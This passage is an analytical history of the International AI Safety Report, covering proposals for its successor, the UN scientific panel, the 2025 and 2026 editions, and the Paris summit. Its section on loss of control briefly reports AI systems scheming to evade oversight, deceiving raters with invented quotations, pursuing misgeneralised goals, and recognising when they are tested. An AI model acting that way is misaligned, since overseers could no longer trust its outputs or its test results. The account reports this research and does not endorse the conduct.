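Pouget and colleagues wrote the most detailed plan for what should follow Paris. It came out of a private workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July. The paper had 24 authors, who cautioned that not all of them agreed with every point. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the interim report. Another, the Oxford political scientist Robert Trager, signed the statements at Beijing and Venice.

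They thought the interim report was the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and an impressive one given how little time and money its writers had. But they saw four limits in it.

1. It covered only advanced, general-purpose systems. That left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already had large effects on societies.
2. It covered only risks, although many countries and companies care as much or more about the benefits.
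3. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain alone wrote the procedures that gave the Chair full editorial control.
4. The writers relied on published sources. They had no way to use classified or proprietary data, or to take in views from the public.

Bengio's invitation in May to companies and civil society groups would help with the last of these, but it would not get him confidential test results, which he had no secure way to handle. The third limit is the most serious for anyone who wants governments to act on the findings. A better second edition could not have fixed it, because the same British rules applied.

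### Why one process could not meet every need

Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could do the whole job, rather than proposing a reformed Report with more countries and a wider scope. Ideally, an assessment would appear every year, cover every important question about AI, meet high scientific standards, use current data from around the world and win the support of governments. They thought each of these goals was hard to meet and that several conflicted.

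Scope is one example. An assessment that covers only the risks of advanced AI implies that these risks matter most, which frustrates governments that worry more about missing out on the technology. Pouget and colleagues put much of the world in this group, including low-income countries, China and France. Widening the scope to satisfy these governments slows the work and creates more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might then complain that the discussion of risk had been diluted.

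Rigour conflicts with being up to date, because assessors who want current evidence must rely on what companies choose to share and check it without peer review.

The hardest conflict, familiar from the IPCC, is between independence and political support. Officials who help draft a text are more likely to accept it, but also more likely to delay and soften it.

These arguments from the nature of the task are good, but they don't quite prove that one organisation must fail. A single body could publish a quick technical report each year and a negotiated one every few years. Pouget and colleagues reject that possibility on practical grounds that they apply to the UN.

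### A slow UN assessment and a yearly report

They proposed dividing the work. The UN would run a broad assessment modelled on the IPCC's, over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved in writing it. It would cover benefits as well as risks, and could set up working groups to make it useful to countries at every level of AI development. They wanted it to concentrate on problems that need international coordination and to avoid repeating other bodies' work. They thought the negotiation itself would be valuable, because the officials who took part would apply what they learned to other talks and to policy at home.

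They admitted that even this might be too ambitious. Later attempts to copy the IPCC had been less influential, the IPCC had become more politicised, and intergovernmental bodies were increasingly gridlocked. As fallbacks, they suggested the biodiversity platform's looser procedures and, with less confidence, the radiation committee's.

A separate body would take over from Bengio's team and report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. An international group of independent academics would control the text, and governments might endorse the list of questions but would do little more. Like Bengio's team, the writers would review existing research. They would have more freedom than UN authors to attempt forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be tempted to distort if they sat in on the drafting. Unlike the Report, the new body would have a permanent home, long-term funding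 and a lasting mandate. It would also be led by a group rather than by one man chosen by Britain, which would partly meet the objection to Bengio having the last word.

To get better evidence, Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries to collect information from companies and filter, combine and anonymise it before publication. This is more specific than the trust Suleyman and Schmidt had relied on in 2023. Governments might encourage honest disclosure through reporting requirements or safe harbour rules that protect companies which share information in good faith. The paper's evidence that companies would cooperate is a remark by one workshop participant, who saw "meaningful interest" from industry, so governments might have to rely mainly on reporting requirements.

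### Who would host the yearly report

Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts on four criteria. Competence meant resources, connections, expertise and experience. Independence meant drawing on many governments and companies without being controlled by any. Robustness meant being able to keep operating during disputes among the host's members or funders. Global inclusiveness required a broad group of countries, including at least those most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI. The researchers presented the ratings as first impressions that compared the hosts with one another.

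| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network of safety institutes was the natural candidate to take over the report, since one of its members already housed the Secretariat. Its staff would know the newest systems and have contacts in the companies, and the British and American institutes had recruited leading technical people. But the network barely existed yet. Ten countries and the EU had promised to form institutes, which varied in size and purpose, and some might lack money for a report. The network was also smaller than the group that had met at Bletchley and did not include China. Its small membership of friendly countries made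 it weak on inclusiveness but strong on robustness, since such a group has fewer disputes.

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had the best record. It had published expert reports every year, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and had worked on AI principles since before the summits. It had also just absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which had grown out of the French and Canadian panel of 2018, so this option would have returned the oldest of the "IPCC for AI" plans to something like its original purpose. India, which was not an OECD member, chaired the partnership. However, neither body included China, and in recent talks on a global tax treaty the OECD had struggled to speak for countries outside its membership. Its members also decide by consensus, so a dispute among them could hold up the work.

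The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation of national academies and scientific unions. Of the three, it is the most independent of governments, and it has wide membership and long-standing links to the UN. But its funders usually pay for one project at a time, and it had only recently increased its work on AI. Companies might take it less seriously than a body backed by governments.

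The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, one of the council's own committees, shows the drawback of that distance. It advises the countries that manage Antarctica under treaty, and its findings on climate change there have been sound. But Pouget and colleagues note that governments had been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002 and had not finished.

They did not choose a host, although they called the OECD "arguably a more reliable choice" than the network. Their minimum condition was that a host be able to include the countries most involved in advanced AI, which leaves fewer options than the table suggests. They doubted that either the network or the OECD could bring China in as an equal. That leaves the Science Council, whose weakness was funding, a problem easier to solve than getting China into the OECD.

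The table does not include the UN. Pouget and colleagues thought that the UN would spread its resources over too many AI topics, that its staff were less knowledgeable than the British institute's, and that running both reports would endanger the independence of the yearly one. They conceded that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led report would probably be the most viable. This shows how much weight they gave to political acceptance, and it matters because governments were about to commit only to a UN panel.

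### The UN's own plan

The UN's advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in September. It first looked at who had been left out of seven recent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group, had joined none.

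Their first recommendation was an independent international scientific panel on AI. They cited the IPCC, the biodiversity platform, the radiation committee and the Antarctic committee as precedents, but said none suited AI well enough to copy. The panel would have 30 to 50 members, some nominated by governments and others self-nominated. They would serve unpaid and in a personal capacity for an initial period of three to five years. The panel would meet mostly online, and perhaps twice a year in person. UN staff would support it, and a steering committee would set its research agenda and allocate its resources.

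The panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agreed and where they needed to do more research. It would also publish a quarterly digest on uses of AI that could help meet the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks appeared. Governments would discuss its findings at a twice-yearly policy dialogue. The advisory body compared this relationship to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences. It expected the panel to build on the work of others, including the British-commissioned report.

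The advisory body's proposed panel differs from the UN process that Pouget and colleagues had in mind. Governments would nominate some members and receive the reports, but they would not help to write or approve them, and the panel would not take several years over an assessment. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely technical, scientist-led process at the UN. They thought it could dilute attention to risk and fail to win the commitment that comes when governments take part. The advisory body would have answered that a panel is more credible if it reaches its findings independently.

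World leaders took up the idea on 22 September 2024, when they adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* at a summit in New York. They committed to establish, within the UN, a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" with balanced geographic representation. The panel would promote scientific understanding by assessing impacts, risks and opportunities, and would draw on existing initiatives and research networks, which could include Bengio's Report. The relevant paragraphs appear in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a page from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

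The Compact left almost all of the design open. Earlier drafts, according to Pouget and colleagues, asked the panel to assess AI's risks every year, but the adopted text sets no frequency and covers opportunities as well as risks. It doesn't settle who would choose the experts, who would pay them or whether governments would approve their reports. The leaders asked the president of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work out the terms with member states. The first informal consultation took place on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025.

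### Whether two reports would compete

The obvious objection to the plan by Pouget and colleagues is that two reports would divide attention and authority. The UN advisory body had argued that governments could pool scientific knowledge most efficiently at the global level, avoiding "fragmented and duplicative efforts". The Manhattan signatories, including Bengio, had also asked for less fragmentation.

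Two reports would compete for the time of experts and officials, which is the smaller worry for rich countries but a real one for others. Few experts could write either report, and the same names recur in 2024. Yi Zeng sat on the Report's advisory panel and the UN's advisory body, and signed the Beijing and Venice statements and the Manhattan Declaration. A ministry with one official working on AI would have to comment on drafts for two processes. Even one can be hard for countries with few specialists, as Kenya's complaint about the IPCC's timetable shows.

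Authority is harder to divide. Suppose the yearly report finds that new models give untrained people real help with making a dangerous pathogen, while the UN assessment, which governments negotiated two years earlier, describes the evidence as unclear. A government that wants stricter rules will cite the yearly report, while one with an AI industry to protect can quote the UN text and point out that every delegation accepted it. Pouget and colleagues foresaw pressure to harmonise the two and advised resisting it, because the yearly report would otherwise lose its independence. But if the contradiction remains, ministers can choose the answer they prefer.

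They suggested that the UN could sign an agreement formally requesting the yearly reports as evidence for its own assessment, and that the two bodies could hold joint events, grant each other observer status and share some advisers or staff. They thought neither body should wait for the other to publish. They also warned the UN against relying on the yearly report as its only source on advanced AI, because countries that had no part in that report might then reject the UN's assessment.

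They cited the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006, as a sign that a report can influence the UN from outside. The UN drew on it without any formal link. The example only partly supports their point, because Stern wrote a single review when the IPCC was already well established, and nobody had to decide each year which of the two to believe.

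A better defence, which they don't make, is that when governments negotiate one text and scientists write another on an overlapping subject, readers can compare the two and see where the negotiators may have softened a finding. Delegates who know this have a reason to be careful. With a single negotiated report, outsiders can compare it only with its own chapters, whose authors governments also help to choose.

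Under this division of labour, the fastest-changing risks would go to the yearly report, which no government would have endorsed, and the report with political weight would cover them years late. A formal UN request would give the yearly report recognition but wouldn't commit anyone to its conclusions. Pouget and colleagues accept this weakness because they think the alternative is worse, and they are probably right about speed. Developers have released several generations of models in the time the IPCC takes to complete one cycle.

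So the objection is weak against their plan, in which the two reports differ in pace, scope and authorship. It is much stronger against the panel that the UN's advisory body recommended. Like Bengio's report, that panel's report would have come out every year, with independent experts in charge of the text and advanced AI within its remit. It would also have carried the UN's name, and governments could fairly have asked why they should pay for Bengio's as well.

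## The final report and its reception at Paris, January and February 2025

Plans for a permanent assessor had not yet been carried out when Bengio's team finished the full Report. The UK government published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened, under the main title *International AI Safety Report*. It covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. It was about 300 pages long, more than twice the length of the interim report, and cited more than 1,300 sources.

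### Who contributed

The 96 contributors were Bengio, a writing group of 29 under Daniel Privitera, Sören Mindermann as scientific lead, 32 senior advisers and the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The interim report's sixteen writers all stayed on. The newcomers included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. He and his colleague Arvind Narayanan, one of the senior advisers, have often argued that people overstate what AI can do. Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu joined as advisers.

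Thirty countries had a member on the panel. Nine were European: Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine. Another nine were in Asia and the Pacific: China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. The United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile had members from the Americas, Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from the Middle East, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa. The EU and the UN had members as before, and the OECD nominated one for the first time, the head of its science and technology directorate. The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, refers to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries". This repeats Mila's mistake, since Bengio chose about two-thirds of the contributors himself.

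Bengio had excluded companies from the interim report, but fourteen reviewed the final one, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not on the list of reviewers. Nineteen civil society and research organisations also reviewed the report, including the Carnegie Endowment, where Pouget and colleagues had criticised the interim process.

According to the UK government's publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), industry and governments had no influence over the content, and the Chair and writers considered all the feedback and included it "where needed". Bengio also thanked the reviewers for making the text more comprehensive. These statements are consistent only if "influence" means control over the text. As with the interim report, outsiders can't check how much the comments affected the text.

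Companies had a more visible effect on the report through the evidence it cites. The report puts an asterisk beside references that came mainly from AI companies, including four of the five it cites for its list of abilities that might let AI systems undermine human control.

### What changed since the interim report

The final report addresses three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them. The interim report had a separate chapter on testing methods, while the final report covers testing as part of risk management. To be more useful to officials, it also identifies gaps in the evidence and the difficult choices policymakers face on each subject.

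The final report kept almost the same scope as the interim report. It still covered only the most capable general-purpose systems and left it to others to cover autonomous weapons and the benefits of AI. It said much more about AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human supervision, because many companies were investing in them. It also added a section on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Open release helps researchers find flaws, but a developer can't recall the copies if a model turns out to be dangerous. The report described a new broad agreement that an open release should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much it adds to or reduces the danger from existing models and other technologies.

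The table compares the two editions on some of the disputed subjects. It describes the evidence at each date.

| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | Final report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training by the end of 2026, if trends held | 40 to 100 times the 2023 maximum | About 100 times, and 10,000 times by 2030 |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | Systems could find and exploit some weaknesses alone, and had found a new one in widely used software with human help |
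| Biological weapons | No clear evidence that AI helped attackers more than the internet did | In new tests, one system sometimes planned production better than experts who had internet access |
| Loss of control | Current systems not capable enough; experts divided on the future | The same, with modest growth in the relevant abilities |
| Jobs | Effect on employment and wages disputed | Still disputed, but people were adopting AI faster than some earlier technologies |

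The evidence on weapons and hacking had changed most. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The International AI Safety Report said that anyone trying to build such a weapon would still need substantial resources and expertise, and that the risk could not be fully assessed because governments classify much of the research. It also said it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more in cyberattacks.

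The International AI Safety Report found progress less clear on the reliability of AI systems. Gilbert + Tobin (2025) highlighted its findings that adding irrelevant information to a prompt could reduce a model's accuracy by 17.5 per cent, and that models still did worse than people on engineering problems that take several days. Some experts thought such failures showed that the models relied on memorised patterns. Others pointed to good results on mathematics problems whose solutions were not in the training data.

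### Loss of control, examined in two steps

The International AI Safety Report divided the dispute over loss of control into two questions: whether future AI systems will be able to undermine human control, and whether they would do so.

The International AI Safety Report listed ten abilities that researchers had proposed could help AI systems undermine human control, such as deceiving people, making copies of themselves, and using knowledge about how people train and deploy them. Researchers did not agree on which combination would be enough. A research organisation that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release reported that it had the basic abilities for simple "scheming", which the report defines as achieving goals by evading human oversight.

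A system might resist interference because a person deliberately told it to, or because its training went wrong. In one study, people under time pressure rated a system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin that was initially in one particular place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place. The report found mixed evidence on whether such faults would become easier or harder to prevent as systems improved.

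The final International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems were unlikely to acquire the necessary abilities in the next several years unless progress was extremely rapid. The interim report had mostly described the range of opinion on the subject. A conditional forecast is more useful to a minister, and later readers can check it.

### Tone, policy and dissent

The interim report had ended by invoking the precautionary principle. The final International AI Safety Report instead describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, might adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but governments that wait for stronger evidence might act too late. The report notes that companies and governments were developing systems that could ease the problem. Some would trigger safety measures when new evidence of a risk appeared, and others would require developers to show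 that a model was safe before releasing it.

Any fair survey of risk management in early 2025 would have had to cover these. They resemble the if-then commitments and safety cases that Bengio had publicly supported, so a critic might see the Chair's preferences in their inclusion.

The writers promised that the Report would not be "in any way prescriptive", and mostly kept to that. However, in a passage on users who trick models into ignoring their safeguards, the Report says that "requiring" live monitoring and other defences for potentially dangerous systems "is critical". The conclusion also repeats the interim report's reference to an "urgent need" for international agreement and for resources to deal with the risks. The IPCC has an independent review editor for each chapter. Bengio's team had none, and such an editor might have questioned the sentence on monitoring.

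Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member, had complained in May about an excessively negative tone and the omission of human rights assessments. The writers seem to have taken the first point. They acknowledge that uncertainty about AI can lead to fatalism, and reply that "AI does not happen to us" and that people's choices decide its future. They also write that in most applications AI helps people and organisations work better. They did less about human rights, which have no section in the table of contents.

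Seoighe was still on the panel, but the final report has no section of differing views like the one that had contained his notes. The changes may have satisfied him. Or members with reservations may have kept them private, since the contributors again said that they disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

### The Chair's note on o3

After the writers had finished the report, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a two-page note about them under his own name. He reported that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and had outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of them. It had also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

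Bengio thought the o3 results suggested that progress might stay fast or even speed up. Developers had improved models mainly by using more computation to train them. The results suggested that they could also gain by letting a trained model use more computation on each problem, for example to work through it in smaller steps. This makes a model more expensive to use, but Bengio noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that showed researchers were bringing the cost down.

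Bengio told readers to assume that AI had become more capable since the risk chapters were written, but he was cautious about what this meant. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on open-ended real-world work, and there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

A company's announcement about an unreleased model would hardly meet the Report's standard for a high-quality source, which includes a clear account of methods and their limits. Without the new material, though, Bengio would have given ministers a survey that was already out of date. He kept it separate from the reviewed chapters, which was a reasonable compromise, and the writers marked the passages it affected. Gilbert + Tobin wondered whether o3 and DeepSeek had already brought the kind of breakthrough that the writers expected developers to need only after 2030.

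### Where Bengio presented it

Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, wrote in a joint foreword that the Report laid the foundation for important discussions at the Paris summit, and that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety". South Korea's minister had written a similar foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* before the Seoul summit.

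According to the UK government's publication page, the summit of 10 and 11 February included a presentation of the Report. Bengio spoke about it in Paris at least twice, but neither occasion was a meeting of national leaders. On Thursday 6 February he presented it at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, as *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) reported in Kenya's *The Standard*. The French foreign ministry's outline of the official week, *AI Action Summit*, lists a scientific conference at another institution on 6 and 7 February and cultural events that weekend, but its entries for those four days don't mention the Report.

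On the summit's second day, Bengio presented the Report at a conference on testing AI that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique organised with Microsoft and other partners (Renaissance Numérique, 2025). The programme, *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies*, lists his presentation from 5.45 to 5.55 pm, before an hour-long panel discussion.

The Report was an official part of the summit's "Trust in AI" track, along with the network of safety institutes and the commitments companies had made at Seoul, according to the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Speakers in the main hall also discussed safety. The University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* describes a panel there on trust, governance and industry commitments.

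*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, was harsher and accused the French hosts of sidelining the Report's scientists. Banners in the hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the programme included no follow-up by the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. RUSI gets one detail wrong, as the scientists' commission dated from Bletchley, not Seoul.

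The report seems to have been sidelined at the Paris summit. The French minister praised it, and one track had room for it, but the organisers did not make it central.

### What the Paris statement left out

The AI Action Summit ended with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which does not name the Report. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing in that passage are those to "information integrity".

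They did want more evidence on some subjects, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs and welcomed another, with the International Energy Agency, on its energy use. The Report had sections on both subjects. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's planned scientific panel and wanted AI governance efforts to avoid duplicating one another.

The final report got less recognition in Paris than the interim report had received in Seoul nine months earlier. In Seoul, leaders had said in an annex that they intended to use assessments such as the Report to guide their policies, and ministers had noted the interim report and said they looked forward to the final one.

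This was not because the signatories were unfamiliar with the project. Twenty-four of the thirty countries with a member on the Report's panel signed, including China, which had not signed the ministerial statement at Seoul. The UN, the OECD and the European Commission also signed. The published list includes 57 countries, with Estonia entered twice, though press reports gave the figure as 60.

Timing doesn't explain the omission either. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the statement dated 30 January, the day after the Report came out. The findings were too recent to have shaped the text, but there was time to add a sentence welcoming the Report. Most likely, the Report did not fit the hosts' agenda well. France and India, which co-chaired the summit, wanted it to be about access, jobs, energy and public investment, whereas the Report was a review of risks that the British had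 begun at a summit with "safety" in its name.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The two governments that declined had both nominated members to the panel, and one of them had commissioned the Report. Any reasons they gave had little to do with the Report.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. It had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, as LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) also reported. Five months later, after a question from Lord Effingham, a minister gave the same explanation for not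 signing in a letter to the House of Lords (Twycross 2025).

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the summit declaration, which Britain had declined to sign. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the decision risked undercutting Britain's reputation for trustworthy AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision and hoped that Britain would stay close to its American partners.

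The United States did not explain its refusal to sign, according to the Law Gazette. The vice-president, JD Vance, suggested a reason when he told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that growth should come before safety. DW noted that he left before the closing address, in which Macron said he too wanted less red tape, but that regulation was necessary for people to trust AI. Transformer had reported before the summit that American officials were unlikely to sign, so Vance's speech was probably not a reaction to anything that happened there.

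Nobody in either government is publicly on record as citing the Report as a reason for refusing to sign. It would have been an odd reason, because the statement did not mention the Report, so refusing to sign withdrew no support from it. Britain's complaint was, if anything, a reason to support the Report, since the government wanted harder questions about security and had paid for a document full of them. The American position was a worse sign for the Report's future. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, who had sat on the panel since the Biden administration, was still listed as the American member, but President Trump had taken office only nine days before publication. Trump's vice-president told the summit that concern about safety had gone too far.

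### Reactions to the Report and to the summit

The refusals drew much of the news coverage of the summit, and the BBC's article about them does not mention the Report. Separate press coverage of the Report concentrated on Bengio. The Standard and the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News (*International report warns against loss of control over AI*) ran almost the same story from Paris, leading with his warning that a "frantic race" between technology companies could have harmful effects. A Canadian article by Lowey (2025), *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*, used the Report's finding on agents for its headline.

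The headline that Hürriyet Daily News and The Standard shared was misleading. The Report described loss of control as a hypothetical risk on which experts were sharply divided, and the warning came from its Chair, Bengio. He had presented the Report and his own worries on the same occasion, as he had in other talks, and reporters understandably combined them. In the press release, where he spoke only as Chair, he was more restrained, calling the Report a "common basis" for policymakers and mentioning both AI's "great potential for society" and its risks.

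Critics who thought that fears about AI were exaggerated mostly addressed the general debate, but the *AI Action Summit Report* from AI for Good, the ITU's AI programme, applied the complaint to the Report. It called the Report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". The contrast is unfair, because the Report recommends no rules and a large part of it concerns technical tools. The Report also covers present harms, and lists scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations first among those it describes as well established. Loss of control takes up about ten of its nearly one hundred pages on risks, roughly as many as the environment.

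In the same account, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain made a more practical criticism, suggesting the verdict "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Ministers had twelve days before the summit to read the 300-page report, or its summary of about ten pages. The UK government added Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions of the summary to its website on 18 February, a week after the summit closed.

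Someone who feared rapid progress could object instead that the writers were too cautious. They forecast that capabilities might advance at any speed from "slow to extremely rapid", which excludes almost nothing, and within weeks Bengio had to add evidence for the faster end. But experts did disagree that widely, and the writers said what would follow if progress was fast. Those who publicly wanted more urgency criticised the summit. Experts told Transformer that its draft statement was a "wasted opportunity" that barely mentioned AI's risks.

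People who worked on technology policy were kinder to the Report. Gilbert + Tobin began a three-week series on it and compared it with the IPCC, whose assessments inform the annual climate conferences. The comparison overstates the summit's role, because climate negotiators formally take up the IPCC's findings and the leaders in Paris did nothing similar with the Report. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* listed the Report first among four main outcomes, although Britain had published it beforehand. Renaissance Numérique credited the Report's release to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which shows how easily readers could mistake an independent report for a British government one.

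### The decision to continue

Bengio's mandate was due to end with the Paris summit. In a press release on 29 January, the UK government announced that he would remain Chair for 2025 and that it would keep providing the Secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The government had agreed with the participating countries to continue the Secretariat, according to its publication page. Mila, which had supplied two of the ten Secretariat staff, announced the same arrangement.

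On the same day, Kyle sent the Report to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. His letter began with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth, then said the Report delivered on the mandate from Bletchley (Kyle, 2025). He called it significant progress towards an international consensus on AI's capabilities and risks, a generous description given how many disagreements the Report records. He did not mention that Britain would continue to run the Secretariat. The committee released the letter on 5 February (UK Parliament, *Correspondence from Secretary of State*, 2025).

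In the press release, Chappaz also said that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term in the general interest", but she offered no French money or staff for it.

The government said that talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, in the network of AI safety institutes and in other forums would inform the choice of a host for the Report. This suggests the UN and the network as possible hosts. Pouget and colleagues had seen problems with both, and had thought the OECD more reliable than the network. The government did not name the OECD, though the OECD had just taken a seat on the Report's panel.

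The Paris statement made the question of who should host the Report more awkward. Most of the governments with members on the Report's panel had now promised to create a scientific panel at the UN and to avoid duplication, but Britain, which ran the Report, had not signed. The Report would remain a largely British operation until the governments agreed on another host. The British government set no deadline for finding one, and Bengio's extension covered only the rest of the year.

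## After Paris: a report without a permanent home and a UN panel, 2025 to 2026

### Two updates between editions

Bengio's late note on o3 had already shown that a yearly report could not keep up with AI. In October 2025 his team began issuing Key Updates, short supplements between full editions. In the foreword to the first, which the UK government published, Bengio wrote that important changes now happened within months and "sometimes weeks".

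The update covered the areas that had changed most since January. New training techniques let systems reason step by step and work alone for longer, so people could use them for more kinds of tasks. The same advances raised new problems involving biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. A second Key Update followed late that year.

In October 2025, some of the writers defended the change in an opinion piece, arguing that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues had proposed a yearly report as the faster half of their two-track plan.

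Key Updates don't replace a full edition. They cover only a few subjects, so a lot depends on which ones the team picks.

### The edition of February 2026

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 and ran to 220 pages, about 80 fewer than the first. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computer science institute, led a team of more than thirty writers. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the earlier editions, advised Bengio on the planning.

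The largest change was to the scope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) covered only "emerging risks", which they defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio explained in his foreword that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel.

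The writers also pointed out that the Bletchley Declaration had singled out risks at the frontier of AI, so the cut brought the Report closer to its original mandate. But the cut went against much of what people had asked for since Bletchley. Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe had wanted more about human rights, and Australia's Bronwyn Fox more about First Nations peoples. The writers now left such subjects to other assessments, chiefly the UN panel, which had no members yet.

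The report's new scope is no more clearly defined than the old one. It still covers the labour market and still has a section on risks to human autonomy, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. It has no section on concentration of power, although Bengio told Transformer that politicians and companies could use AI to entrench themselves and that people paid too little attention to this risk.

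Bengio and colleagues also tried to be more specific about the future, using scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. Progress up to 2030 could still slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically, but the report now includes possible causes. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Officials can watch for those causes, which makes the forecast more useful than the 2025 edition's "slow to extremely rapid".

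The International AI Safety Report found that companies had released several models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models also recognised more often when they were being tested, which made a clean result weaker evidence of safety than it had been in 2024.

The Chair's office's press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026) made one finding sound stronger than the report did. According to the release, AI could complete some programming tasks that take a person "multiple hours". The report put the length of tasks that agents complete reliably at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Both can be true, because a system may complete a long task on some attempts and fail on others, but a minister who read only the release would not have learned that the tasks agents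 complete reliably were much shorter.

Eighteen companies reviewed the drafts, four more than in 2025, including OpenAI for the first time. Zhipu, the Chinese developer that had reviewed the previous edition, did not review this one, and neither did any other leading Chinese developer, although China still had a member on the Expert Advisory Panel.

### The American decision

Twenty-nine countries nominated members of the advisory panel for this edition, all of the thirty from 2025 except the United States. The EU, the OECD and the UN also nominated members, bringing the total to 32, which is why the Report describes its backers as "over 30 countries and international organisations".

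Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version, meaning that the United States withheld its name from the list of supporters. Governments do not approve the Report. Panel members gave "technical feedback only", and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

The American government gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department, whose official had been on the panel in 2025, did not answer a request for comment. The government may have disliked the findings, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general. In January it had left the World Health Organization, the Paris climate agreement and the IPCC.

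The second explanation fits the evidence better. Nine days after the Report came out, the United States also opposed the UN's panel, which had not yet written anything to object to. If members of the Report's panel could still record their dissent, as Seoighe had, the Americans chose to leave the list instead of disputing the text. But nobody has published the American comments on the drafts, so a disagreement over the content remains possible.

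The decision did not delay publication, because the Chair has the final say. The report mainly lost political weight, since most of the leading developers are American and only their own government could easily compel them to act on the findings. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

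### Delhi and after

India hosted the next summit later in February. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the Report, as the South Korean and French ministers had done before their countries' summits. Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data, which was not the Report's subject. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, promised that the organisers would "showcase" the Report in Delhi.

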